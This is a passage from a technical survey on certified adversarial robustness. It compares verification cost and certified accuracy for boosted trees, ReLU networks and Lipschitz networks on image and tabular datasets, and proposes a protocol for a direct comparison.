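| Boosted trees | MNIST | 0.3 | fast bound | 4.6 seconds | 84.2% |
| Boosted trees | MNIST | 0.3 | exact solver | 5.5 days | 87.5% |
| Boosted trees | FMNIST | 0.1 | fast bound | 4.2 seconds | 74.1% |
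| Boosted trees | FMNIST | 0.1 | exact solver | 3.3 days | 76.8% |
| AD-CERT | MNIST | 0.3 | α,β-CROWN | 15 hours | 94.0% |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | α,β-CROWN | 73 hours | 65.1% |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | α,β-CROWN | 10 hours | 35.8% |
| AD-CERT | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | α,β-CROWN | 43 hours | 28.2% |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | score gap | 8 seconds | 40.4% |

The fast bound lowers the trees' figures by about three percentage points but takes seconds instead of days. These lower figures are still better than those of the MNIST network by Xiao and colleagues and both FMNIST networks in the 2019 table. With exact verification, the trees have no speed advantage. The solver took 5.5 days for the MNIST trees, while α,β-CROWN took 15 hours for AD-CERT at the same radius.

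For ReLU networks, fast verifiers certify fewer images than a complete verifier, and the size of the gap depends on the radius. Kaulen and colleagues quote published results for two MTL-IBP networks trained on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, fast verifiers certified 51.4% of the images and a complete verifier certified 63.2%, a gap of about 12 points. At 8/255, the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%, a gap of less than one point.

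This helps explain why AD-CERT takes longest to verify at 2/255. Melis and colleagues first attack each correctly classified image, then try three fast verifiers in turn, and use the slow search only for images still undecided. At 2/255, many more images probably reach that last step.

Comparing training methods takes much longer because researchers have to verify many networks. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent about 1,310 hours verifying ten MTL-IBP networks and 1,590 hours verifying eleven SABR networks, or about 130 to 145 hours per network, using one H100 graphics processor per experiment. To save time, they used fast verifiers to choose which of the 300 settings to put through complete verification.

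They also tested limits shorter than the full 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, the total fell to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR, and most of the same networks remained on the Pareto front. On TinyImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds was enough, which cut the time from 208 to 119 hours for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 for SABR.

Longer limits still raised certified accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend them for final published scores and shorter ones for choosing between settings. That advice is safest when all the networks share an architecture, as they did in this test, because a short limit may favour smaller networks.

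## Comparing the two on tabular data

Trees are a common choice for tables, so the most useful comparison would certify trees and networks on the same tabular data. No published study seems to do this under one protocol. The main ℓ∞ results on tables are for trees, the main results for networks use the ℓ2 norm, and researchers choose their own radii. The separate results still show how much robust training helps trees, and that some certified accuracies are no better than a constant classifier's.

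### Choosing a radius from the data

Papers on images share conventional radii, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Tables have no such convention, because their columns hold different quantities in different units. According to Gerlach and colleagues, earlier papers chose the radius for each table arbitrarily. Their own procedure looks for the radius at which an attacker could flip 10% of the correct answers of an ordinary random forest. They define the attacker's success rate as

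η(ε) = 1 − (adversarial accuracy at ε) / (clean accuracy)

and search for the ε at which η is 10%. For a forest with a clean accuracy of 80%, this is the radius at which its robust accuracy falls to 72%.

Their reported adversarial accuracies probably count only correct predictions, in which case they are certified accuracies. Taken literally, their definition also counts wrong predictions that stay the same under perturbation. But that would make an imperfect forest's success rate negative at ε = 0, and the reported adversarial accuracies never exceed the clean accuracies.

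The search starts with a tuned forest and a first guess for ε. An exact solver checks for each test record whether some perturbation within ε causes a misclassification. The program compares the success rate with the 10% target, updates ε by Newton's method, and repeats. It also stores the smallest successful perturbation for each record, so later rounds can skip many checks. Gerlach and colleagues chose a low target because large perturbations are more likely to trigger a detector.

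Much of this search can run on smaller forests. The number of trees had little effect on the resulting radius, and using a tenth of the trees made the search 10 to over 1,000 times faster. But on the larger or more complex tables, deeper forests led to smaller radii, which suggests that they are easier to fool.

### Results at the calibrated radii

The table shows the six data sets and four of the eight training methods. Wine covers three types of wine, Ionosphere contains radar signals, and the malware data describe computers that may become infected. The boosted stumps use the robust training of Andriushchenko and Hein. Each cell gives median clean accuracy, then median certified accuracy, in percent. The last column shows the score of a constant classifier.

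| Data set | ε (ℓ∞) | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Four-case forest | Boosted stumps | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 97 / 86 | 97 / 86 | 95 / 88 | 94 / 83 | 40 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92 / 83 | 94 / 92 | 94 / 88 | 92 / 90 | 64 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73 / 70 | 70 / 69 | 74 / 71 | 73 / 72 | 70 |
| Adult | 0.0033 | 85 / 84 | 85 / 84 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 | – |
| Malware | 0.007 | 58 / 41 | 59 / 58 | 60 / 57 | 60 / 60 | – |
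| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 77 / 10 | 77 / 76 | 76 / 73 | 78 / 78 | – |

Robust training makes a very large difference on card fraud but very little difference on Adult. On German credit, no method is clearly better than a constant classifier. The test set has about 200 people, so the boosted stumps' lead of two percentage points is about four people.

The last three rows have no constant rate because Gerlach and colleagues sampled the larger tables in a way that changed the mix of classes. Without that rate, the boosted stumps' results are hard to judge, because their clean and certified accuracies are equal on all three tables, as a constant classifier's would be. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can easily gain robustness by mostly predicting the majority class.

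A forest trained on randomly perturbed copies of the German credit records had the highest clean accuracy of the eight methods, 78%, but a certified accuracy of only 50%. Random noise rarely produces the worst-case perturbation, so training on it offers little protection.

The radii differ by a factor of about 400. They measure how fragile a forest is, not how much an attacker can change the input. If a feature covers a range of $100,000 and is scaled to [0, 1], a radius of 0.00015 allows a change of $15, and most fraudsters could change it by more.

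The calibration also depends on the particular forest. The chosen radius is meant to make an ordinary forest lose about 10% of its correct answers, but the ordinary forests in the table lose almost 90% on card fraud and about 1% on Adult. Gerlach and colleagues tuned the forests separately for the two experiments, so differences in settings such as depth may explain these discrepancies.

A radius calibrated only on forests would make a comparison with networks one-sided, since the same radius might change far more or far fewer of a network's answers. One remedy is to calibrate a second radius on an ordinary network and test both kinds of model at both radii.

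Exact verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the data set. Ordinary boosted trees and those trained with the four-case rule were the fastest to verify, but also among the least robust. Forests usually took about ten times as long. The tuned models differed in size, so these times don't show whether boosting itself makes verification easier.

### What a perturbation means in a table

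Gerlach and colleagues number the categories of a feature such as occupation and treat the numbers as an ordinary numerical feature. If k categories are spread evenly from 0 to 1, neighbours are 1/(k − 1) apart, and an ordinary tree puts its threshold halfway between them. At ε = 0.06, a perturbation can cross such a threshold only if the feature has at least ten categories. The certificate therefore does not cover an applicant who lies about a feature with fewer categories. With ten or more, it covers a move to the next category on the list but not to a distant one, even if the order is alphabetical.

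The usual alternative, one-hot encoding, gives each category its own column, which is 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others. This puts all categories the same distance apart, but it can bias a comparison against networks. With ε = 0.1, the inputs a verifier checks include an applicant who is 0.9 clerk and 0.1 teacher. This change doesn't affect a tree that splits at 0.5, but it usually shifts a network's scores. The network may then lose a certificate because of an input that no real applicant could have.

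A fair test holds the categorical columns fixed while it perturbs the numeric ones, then repeats the check for every combination of categories the attacker could claim. Ten occupations and four marital statuses require 40 checks per applicant, and the prediction is certified if all 40 succeed. This works for both trees and networks, as long as there aren't too many combinations to check.

Another option is a learned embedding, which replaces each category with a short list of numbers. Robust training can place categories that are easy to swap close together. But the meaning of ε then depends on the embedding, so two models can be compared at the same ε only if they share an embedding.

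Features that the attacker can't change are simpler to handle. Box-based tree verifiers and IBP both accept a separate radius for each feature, so the radius for these features can be set to zero.

A cost-based limit instead gives the attacker one budget for all features. Suppose overstating income takes one unit of effort per $1,000, adding a year of employment takes five units, and the budget is ten. The applicant can then claim $10,000 more, or two more years, or $5,000 and one year. If every feature is measured in units of effort, this is an ordinary ℓ1 limit, for which exact verification is NP-complete even for boosted stumps. A method that needs less computation gives each feature its own limit, here $10,000 and two years, and uses an ℓ∞ verifier. Any prediction it certifies is also safe under the budget, but it may fail to certify some safe predictions because it lets the applicant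 make both changes in full.

### Boosted trees on three tables

Andriushchenko and Hein certified boosted stumps and trees on data about breast cancer, diabetes and RNA sequences (cod-rna), with every feature scaled to [0, 1]. Each cell below again gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent. The trees have depth 4. All the certified figures are exact.

| Data set | ε (ℓ∞) | Ordinary stumps | Robust stumps | Ordinary trees | Robust trees | Constant |
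|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 97.1 / 1.5 | 94.9 / 89.1 | 99.3 / 19.0 | 99.3 / 93.4 | 65–75 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 75.3 / 45.5 | 72.7 / 68.2 | 77.3 / 44.8 | 72.7 / 64.3 | 65 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 95.3 / 57.2 | 88.8 / 77.4 | 96.6 / 58.4 | 93.1 / 78.7 | 67 |

For ordinary trees on cod-rna, the paper's main results list 62.4% as exact, but its more detailed results list 62.4% as the accuracy under attack and 58.4% as exact. The table uses 58.4%. For breast cancer, the constant rate is 65% over the whole data set but probably about 75% in the test set.

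Without robust training, every model has lower certified accuracy than a constant classifier. Robustly trained trees beat the constant classifier on breast cancer, with 93.4% certified accuracy and no loss of clean accuracy. On cod-rna, they beat it by about 12 percentage points but lose 3.5 points of clean accuracy.

On diabetes, the robust trees certify 99 of the 154 test records, the robust stumps certify 105, and stumps trained with the four-case rule certify 107. Always predicting "no diabetes" would get about 100 right. With so few records, the margin of error is more than seven percentage points either way, so none of these models is clearly better than always predicting "no diabetes". Smoothed stumps certified 71% to 72% at the same radius in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, but an attacker can change the inputs less under those norms.

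The radii need to be interpreted as cautiously as the accuracies. Andriushchenko and Hein took the breast cancer radius from earlier work. For the other two datasets, they reduced the earlier radii so that robust classifiers could still reach a test error comparable to that of ordinary ones. The small losses in clean accuracy are therefore partly due to their choice of radii. In a dataset of patients aged 21 to 81, a radius of 0.05 covers an error of three years in age. Whether that is enough depends on how the data were recorded.

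Depth affects ordinary and robust trees very differently, as these certified accuracies show:

| Data set | Training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | ordinary | 55.2% | 44.8% | 16.9% |
| Diabetes | robust | 63.6% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| cod-rna | ordinary | 63.0% | 58.4% | 51.0% |
| cod-rna | robust | 78.4% | 78.7% | 78.9% |

The clean accuracy of the ordinary diabetes trees stays between 77% and 78% at every depth, so it does not reveal the drop from 55.2% to 16.9%. The pattern agrees with the smaller radii that Gerlach and colleagues found for deeper forests. Robust training removes the problem on both tables, but the extra depth then brings almost no benefit.

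Exact verification is much easier on tabular data than on images. For the robust trees, it took 1.1 seconds on diabetes, 5.8 seconds on breast cancer and 32 minutes on cod-rna, whose test set has 271,617 records. The cod-rna run took about seven milliseconds per record, so loose bounds are rarely necessary when comparing trees of this size on tabular data.

### Certified networks on tables

Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of certified networks on tabular data in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*. They trained six types of Lipschitz network, each with four hidden layers, on 121 classification data sets from the public UCI repository. The certificates cover input changes measured in the ℓ2 norm.

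Many Lipschitz networks limit each layer separately. Juston and colleagues instead write the condition for several layers together as one large matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. They factor this matrix so that they only need to check a few smaller blocks. Training can then adjust an unrestricted matrix W, from which the program computes weights that always meet the condition. A basic step in this calculation is

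M = W(αI + WᵀW)^(−1/2),

where α is positive. If W is a single number w, this is w/√(α + w²), which is always between −1 and 1. With α = 1, for example, w = 3 becomes 0.95.

The table gives mean accuracies over all 121 data sets. LDLT is the paper's method and comes in two versions, an ordinary layered one and a residual one. The residual version adds a transformed copy of a block's input to its output. Sandwich is an earlier design by Wang and Manchester.

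| Network | Clean | ℓ2 radius 0.28 | ℓ2 radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 72.2% | 55.9% | 48.4% |
| LDLT, residual | 70.2% | 52.9% | 44.9% |
| LDLT, layered | 72.2% | 42.9% | 35.4% |

The two networks with the highest clean accuracy differ in certified accuracy by 13 percentage points at both radii, so clean accuracy is a poor predictor of certified accuracy for networks too. Sandwich ranked first at every certified radius. Its advantage over residual LDLT was fairly consistent but small. At radius 0.28, Sandwich did better on 81 of the 121 tables, with a median difference of two points.

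AOL came last at every radius on the tabular data. On CIFAR-10, however, it had the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.42 among the Lipschitz networks trained without generated images, so rankings on images may not hold for tabular data.

At a radius of 1.0, the residual LDLT network has an average certified accuracy of 21.7%. *Delete UCI_N6*, a change to the project's public files that removed results for networks with six hidden layers, lists 24.8% for Sandwich at that radius. A constant classifier that predicts the larger class has a certified accuracy of at least 50% on any two-class table, at every radius. The UCI tables have between 2 and 100 classes, so the constant classifier's average across them is uncertain, but it is probably higher than both networks' figures. Averaging over such different tables is useful for ranking networks but doesn't show how many tables they beat a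 constant classifier on.

Networks can also combine a Lipschitz limit with random noise. *SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) limits how much the first part of a network can stretch a perturbation, and adds noise to that part's output instead of to the input. If smoothing guarantees a radius R at that point, and the first part stretches changes of up to size γ by at most a factor L, the certified radius of the whole network is at least the smaller of R/L and γ. For example, if R = 0.6 and L = 0.5, then R/L is 1.2, so the guaranteed radius is 1.2 when γ = 2 and 1.0 when γ = 1.

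Zhong and Tandon tested SPLITZ on Adult, with 14 features and 12,661 test records, and on Law School, with 7 features and 1,459 test records, where the task is to predict whether an applicant will pass the bar exam. On both tables, SPLITZ had a better trade-off between accuracy and certified radius than smoothing or a local Lipschitz limit alone. They present these results as curves and don't compare them with the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, which is about 75% on Adult.

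Adult is the only tabular dataset on which researchers have certified both kinds of model, but the results can't be combined or used to rank the models because they differ in norm, feature scaling, accuracy measure and test records. The boosted stumps tested by Gerlach and colleagues reach 85% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0033. The smoothed stumps of Horváth and colleagues reach a balanced certified accuracy of 68.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with differently scaled features and the categorical features held fixed. SPLITZ reports ℓ2 certification curves for a neural network.

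### Why comparisons based on attacks mislead

Researchers often compare trees and networks on tabular data by attacking both, which can make trees look far more robust than they are. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the model's score changes fastest, but a tree's score is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Attacks that only estimate the gradient have the same problem. ZOO, for example, changes a feature slightly in both directions and compares the model's outputs. Suppose a stump approves applicants with a credit score of at least 0.40, and an applicant has 0.43. ZOO might test 0.4299 and 0.4301, get the same output for both, and stop. Lowering the credit score by slightly more than 0.03 would change the decision. Square Attack instead tries larger random changes and keeps those that lower the model's score for the correct class.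 On phishing and network-intrusion data, XGBoost looks almost fully robust to ZOO but is clearly vulnerable to Square Attack.

A gradient attack may work well on a network but poorly on trees, so a table of accuracies under attack can make the trees look more robust only because the attack doesn't suit them. Using the strongest available attack for each model reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Andriushchenko and Hein attacked their trees with random changes of the largest allowed size, which need no gradients. On the diabetes dataset, their ordinary trees of depth 8 still had an accuracy of 31.2% under this attack, nearly twice the exact robust accuracy of 16.9%.

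TabularBench, a benchmark for neural networks on tabular data, also relies on attacks. Such benchmarks can show that a model is fragile and can account for realistic rules, such as that a loan's total must match its instalments. But they can't replace certificates for comparing networks with trees.

### Properties that hold for every input

A certificate that covers only changes within a fixed radius may be the wrong guarantee for a security classifier. Suppose a classifier detects fake accounts partly by follower count, and an attacker can buy followers cheaply. A certificate for changes of up to 100 followers is of little use against an attacker who buys 10,000.

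A global property covers every input and changes of any size. Monotonicity, for example, might require that gaining followers never makes an account look less suspicious. For boosted stumps, one adds up the steps at each threshold on that feature and checks that the suspicion score never falls. If the score rises by 1 at 500 followers and falls by 0.4 at 5,000, the property fails. For a ReLU network, it is enough that no weight on any path from that feature to the output is negative. This condition is easy to enforce in training, but it excludes some monotone networks.

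Another property limits the total influence of a cheap feature. If the stumps on followers can together change the score by at most 0.6, buying followers cannot flip a prediction whose score is more than 0.6 from the decision boundary. This certifies many predictions at once without anyone having to choose ε for that feature.

Neither property replaces a local certificate. Monotonicity doesn't stop an attacker from removing followers, and a constant classifier satisfies both properties. Comparisons of these properties should therefore also report clean accuracy and the constant rate.

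### A protocol for the missing experiment

A direct comparison is feasible with existing tools. The following choices would make its results interpretable.

| Choice | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Numerical tables | breast cancer and cod-rna |
| Mixed tables | Adult and the Lending Club loans |
| Norms | ℓ∞ for the main comparison, ℓ2 for a second one |
| Radii | 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, plus radii calibrated on an ordinary forest and an ordinary network |
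| Trees, ℓ∞ | XGBoost, tuned random forest, GROOT forest, bound-trained boosted stumps and trees |
| Networks, ℓ∞ | ordinary, adversarially trained, IBP, MTL-IBP and SortNet |
| Models, ℓ2 | exactly smoothed stumps, Sandwich network, smoothed network and SPLITZ |
| Verifiers, ℓ∞ | sorting for stumps, mixed-integer program for deeper trees, α,β-CROWN for ReLU networks, score gap for SortNet |
| Baselines | constant classifier and logistic regression |

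Every model should use the same numerical features, scaled once with limits taken from the training data after removing implausible values. The main test should keep categories fixed. A second test on the mixed tables could let the attacker change one category that an applicant could plausibly falsify, with a separate check for each possible value.

Logistic regression is a useful baseline because its certificates are exact and take almost no computation. Its ℓ2 radius is the distance to the decision boundary, and its ℓ∞ radius is |w·x + b| divided by the ℓ1 norm of w. If a robust ensemble or network can't outperform it, the extra complexity isn't justified.

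Researchers should give each method the same time for tuning, including the choice of training radius, and select settings on validation data only. The tree solver should check whether any perturbation within ε changes the answer, instead of searching for the smallest one that does. Andriushchenko and Hein found that this made verification about a hundred times faster. Trees and ReLU networks should have the same time limit per record, and researchers should report the share of records left undecided and the accuracy under a suitable attack.

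The small breast cancer table needs several random splits, because a single test set of 137 records has a margin of error of about four percentage points at a certified accuracy of 93%. One split is enough for cod-rna, where the margin is below 0.2 points.

The researchers should also compare the models record by record. Suppose that, out of 1,000 records, 60 are certified only for the trees and 45 only for the network. The trees lead by 1.5 percentage points, but a difference of 15 among the 105 records certified for only one model could easily be due to chance. If the lead is larger than chance would explain, accuracy under attack can show whether the trees are more robust or only easier to certify, as it did on Fashion-MNIST.

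## Choosing between clean accuracy and certified radius

Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, and training for a larger radius usually lowers clean accuracy too. This loss of accuracy can have three causes. The data may contain points of different classes that are too close together for any classifier to certify both, in which case only a smaller radius or different features can help. The model family may be unable to draw a boundary far enough from the points, in which case a different model is needed. Or the model may be robust but the verifier fails to prove it, in which case the solution is a stronger verifier or training that makes proofs easier.

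### The ceiling set by the data

Suppose two loan applicants have identical records except for their scaled incomes, which are 0.40 and 0.48, and only the second repaid. With ε = 0.05, an attacker can move both incomes to 0.44. A classifier assigns one label at that point, so it is wrong for one of the two applicants. In general, no classifier can be certified correct on two points of different classes that are at most 2ε apart, because the point halfway between them is within ε of both.

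Vos and Verwer use this fact to derive an upper bound on the certified accuracy of any classifier. If 100 points contain 12 conflicting pairs, and no point belongs to more than one pair, a classifier must fail on at least one point in each pair, so it can certify at most 88 points. The pairs must be disjoint because one point can conflict with many others. If a single defaulter sits among five borrowers who repaid, a classifier can resolve all five conflicts by failing on the defaulter, so it loses one point instead of five.

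The lowest limit comes from the largest possible set of disjoint pairs, called a maximum matching, which standard algorithms find quickly. Vos (*Decision Tree Learning*, 2025) uses a theorem by König to prove the limit for two classes. If the maximum matching among 100 points has 12 pairs, removing some set of 12 points eliminates every conflict. Some classifier, possibly a very complicated one, can then certify the other 88, so the limit is exact for those 100 points. With three or more classes, the limit still holds but may be too high. For example, three mutually conflicting points from three classes contain only one disjoint pair, so the limit allows two certified points, but no classifier can certify more than one.

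When the calculation is repeated at larger radii, the accuracy ceiling eventually falls to the share of the majority class. At ε = 0.1, the ceiling is already that low for a dataset of blood donors but has not moved for one on printing faults. Vos therefore chose three radii for each of eight datasets, at which the ceiling had fallen by a quarter, a half and three quarters of its range. The approximate ceilings below follow from that rule. The tree scores are the best test results among the robust methods that Vos lists for each dataset.

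| Data set | ε (ℓ∞) | Ceiling, roughly | Best robust tree | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.28 | 91% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Breast cancer | 0.39 | 83% | 81.8% | 65% |
| Breast cancer | 0.45 | 74% | 77.4% | 65% |
| Ionosphere | 0.20 | 91% | 84.5% | 64% |
| Ionosphere | 0.28 | 82% | 84.5% | 64% |
| Ionosphere | 0.36 | 73% | 77.5% | 64% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 91% | 64.9% | 65% |
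| Diabetes | 0.07 | 83% | 64.9% | 65% |
| Diabetes | 0.09 | 74% | 64.9% | 65% |

Three scores exceed the ceiling, probably because the ceiling is for the whole data set, while the test sets contain only about 71 and 137 records. A small sample contains fewer close pairs, so its ceiling is higher. For the same reason, a ceiling computed on any sample tends to overstate what a classifier can achieve on future records.

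On the breast cancer and ionosphere datasets, the trees come close to the limit, so the closeness of samples from different classes explains most of the accuracy they lose. Similarly, on the training data, Vos and Verwer's solver-built trees sometimes reached the limit with only one or two levels of splits.

On the diabetes dataset, no robust tree did better than a constant classifier, although the ceiling at ε = 0.05 is about 91%. The verifier is exact for a single tree, so unproven robustness can't explain the gap either. The ceiling assumes a classifier built with access to every point's label. Without an attacker, that ceiling is 100%, while the boosted trees discussed earlier reach a clean accuracy of about 78%. Much of the gap therefore comes from the difficulty of predicting diabetes from eight measurements, which none of the three causes covers.

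### Well-separated classes can still need a huge tree

In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) studied decision trees on r-separated data, where any two points of different classes are at least 2r apart in the ℓ∞ norm. For d features between −1 and 1, they proved that a tree of depth at most 6d/r can classify every training point correctly. They did this by cutting each feature into intervals about r wide, which makes the cells too small to hold points of both classes.

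This guarantee is weak in practice. With 8 features and r = 0.1, it allows a depth of 480. For a fixed r, the number of nodes can grow exponentially with the number of features, and Moshkovitz and colleagues showed that some data require this. Their example dataset contains every combination of −1 and 1 across d features, and the label depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. Points of different classes are at least 2 apart, but a tree with accuracy 0.5 + γ needs at least γ2^d nodes. For 20 features and an accuracy of 60%, that is about 105,000 nodes. A ReLU network can first push each input towards −1 or 1 and then count the negatives, using a number of units proportional to d. The accuracy lost by using a small tree on this dataset is therefore due entirely to the model family.

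Much smaller models suffice if a weighted average of the features separates the classes. Let the weights w be positive and sum to 1, after flipping the sign of some features if necessary. Suppose w·x is at least γ for every positive point and at most −γ for every negative one. Pick a feature at random with probabilities w and a threshold at random between −1 and 1. For a positive point, the chance that the feature exceeds the threshold is

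(1 + w·x)/2 ≥ ½ + γ/2,

and a negative point falls below the threshold with at least the same probability. Some single stump must therefore be right on at least about ½ + γ/2 of the points, however one weights them. Boosting can combine such stumps into a vote with an error of at most e, using on the order of (1/γ²) log(1/e) stumps. This number doesn't depend on d.

The vote can also be robust. Every stump votes "positive" when its feature is high enough, so raising a feature can never turn a positive answer into a negative one. The worst perturbation within ε therefore lowers every feature of a positive point by ε and raises every feature of a negative point by ε. Training on these shifted points covers the whole box around each original point. Shifting by γ/2 leaves a margin of γ/2, so the method still works and guarantees robustness up to a radius of γ/2.

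Real tables satisfy these conditions only partly. Moshkovitz and colleagues measured 13 tables, and eight had no nearly identical records with different labels. In the other five, they had to remove between 3% and 32% of the records to eliminate these conflicts. The share that remains is the matching ceiling at a radius close to zero. It was lowest, at 68%, for a table on criminal reoffending. All 12 features in that table are yes-or-no answers, so many people with different outcomes have identical records.

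Separation by a weighted average usually required removing more records, and the remaining margins were often tiny. For breast cancer, the margin γ was 0.0003, which guarantees a radius of only 0.00015. The model can be more robust than this guarantee, but the extra robustness is not always useful. On diabetes, the new method had an average robustness of 0.15, compared with 0.08 for a robustly trained tree, but its accuracy was 65%, the same as a constant classifier's.

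The measured distances can also mislead when copies of the data are scaled differently. Moshkovitz and colleagues give a smallest distance of 0.11 between the classes on diabetes, which would rule out any conflict at ε = 0.05. But Vos chose that radius because the ceiling had already fallen by a quarter of its range. One copy of the data probably ran from −1 to 1 and the other from 0 to 1, which would double every distance in the first.

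### What boosted trees lose as the radius grows

Andriushchenko and Hein trained robust boosted trees of depth 4 and 8 at various radii on diabetes, cod-rna and images of sandals and sneakers, then measured clean accuracy. On diabetes and cod-rna, accuracy fell as the radius grew. On the shoe images, robust training slightly improved clean accuracy over a range of radii. This gain probably occurs at small radii, because at ε = 0.1 the robust trees of depth 4 were about two percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

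Traffic signs show a similar effect at a single radius, 8/255. In distinguishing roadworks signs from 100 speed-limit signs, robust training raised the clean accuracy of depth-8 trees from 91.3% to 94.0%. It also helped at depth 2, but at depth 4 it lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 97.4%. The gains plausibly occur because robust training moves thresholds away from the training points, which can also help with new images. Because the results are mixed, robust training can't be relied on to raise clean accuracy.

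These sweeps show how clean accuracy changes with the training radius. Choosing a model also requires knowing its certified accuracy at the radius relevant to the application.

### Pareto fronts for certified networks

Kaulen and colleagues searched for the Pareto fronts of four training methods: IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with CROWN.

An automated search fitted a statistical model to the settings already tried, predicted clean and certified accuracy for untried settings, and picked the one most likely to extend the Pareto front. It could change the learning rate, training schedule, training radius, attack and balance between the losses. Fast verifiers guided the search. Their rankings of the finalists matched those from complete verification almost exactly on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but less closely on some other tasks, so the search may have missed some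 good networks on those tasks.

The table compares the results with those of CTBench, an earlier benchmark in which Mao and colleagues tuned each method by grid search. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Task | Method | CTBench | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
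| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
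| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.6 / 21.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that older methods are much closer to newer ones than earlier papers suggested. The clearest case is CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where retuning cut its gap to MTL-IBP from 7.3 to 3.6 points in certified accuracy and from 11.2 to 3.5 points in clean accuracy. But plain IBP remains 8.5 points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy at 2/255, and on TinyImageNet the gap grew from 7.9 to 9.1 points.

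Progress has stalled at 8/255, where the retuned certified accuracies of all four methods lie within 1.1 points of each other and every method contributes to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best among networks with higher clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP do best when certified accuracy has priority. At the smaller radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP reach the front. SABR generally gives the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy.

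SABR's results at 8/255 show why one setting per method is not enough. Retuning raised its clean accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered its certified accuracy by 1.1. Neither setting is better on both measures, so the choice depends on the application.

Some of the improvement came from settings that later papers had dropped. IBP training can use the mixture

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss),

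where κ originally fell from 1 to 0 during training. Related work later did without this transition, but Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP does better with more weight on the clean loss for longer. Training at a larger radius than the test radius also had a strong effect on the balance between the accuracies.

Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for validation, to measure how much tuning on the test images had inflated their scores. The fronts tuned on test images beat the new ones everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that published scores substantially overstate how well these networks work on new images.

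If 300 equally good networks had scores that differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point, the best score would overstate its network's performance by about 1.4 points. Methods with more trials would benefit more from this inflation.

### The dial in a Lipschitz network

A 1-Lipschitz network for two classes can output a single number f(x), whose sign gives the class and whose size |f(x)| is a certified ℓ2 radius. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, show that a single parameter of the training loss can control the trade-off between accuracy and radius. With labels y of +1 and −1, one such loss is

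log(1 + exp(−τ y f(x))),

where τ is called the temperature. Compare a point that is safely right, with y f(x) = 0.5, and one that is slightly wrong, with y f(x) = −0.1. At τ = 1, the wrong point pulls on the network only 1.4 times as hard as the safe one, so training spends much of its effort on extending radii that are already large. At τ = 20, it pulls about 19,000 times as hard, and training concentrates on correcting mistakes.

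The margin m in the hinge loss, max(0, m − y f(x)), controls the trade-off more directly. A point's loss is zero once it is classified correctly with a certified radius of at least m, and training then ignores it. Two points of different classes less than 2m apart can't both reach zero loss, so the distance between classes again limits the certified radius.

With a suitable loss setting, a network of only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The BRONet with 68 million parameters, trained for larger radii and without generated images, reached 81.6%. Low clean accuracy in a Lipschitz network can therefore result from the loss setting. At the other extreme, as τ approaches zero, training maximises the average of y f(x), in which wrong answers count negatively. Béthune and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier can have an error close to 50% even when the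 classes don't overlap.

In the CIFAR-10 results that Lai and colleagues collected, the best choice of network and loss depends on the radius. CPL and AOL are two older Lipschitz networks, and the annealing loss gives less weight to images with large score gaps. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
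| BRONet-M, without annealing loss | 80.5 | 68.9 | 56.3 | 42.7 |
| BRONet-M, with annealing loss | 81.2 | 69.7 | 55.6 | 40.7 |
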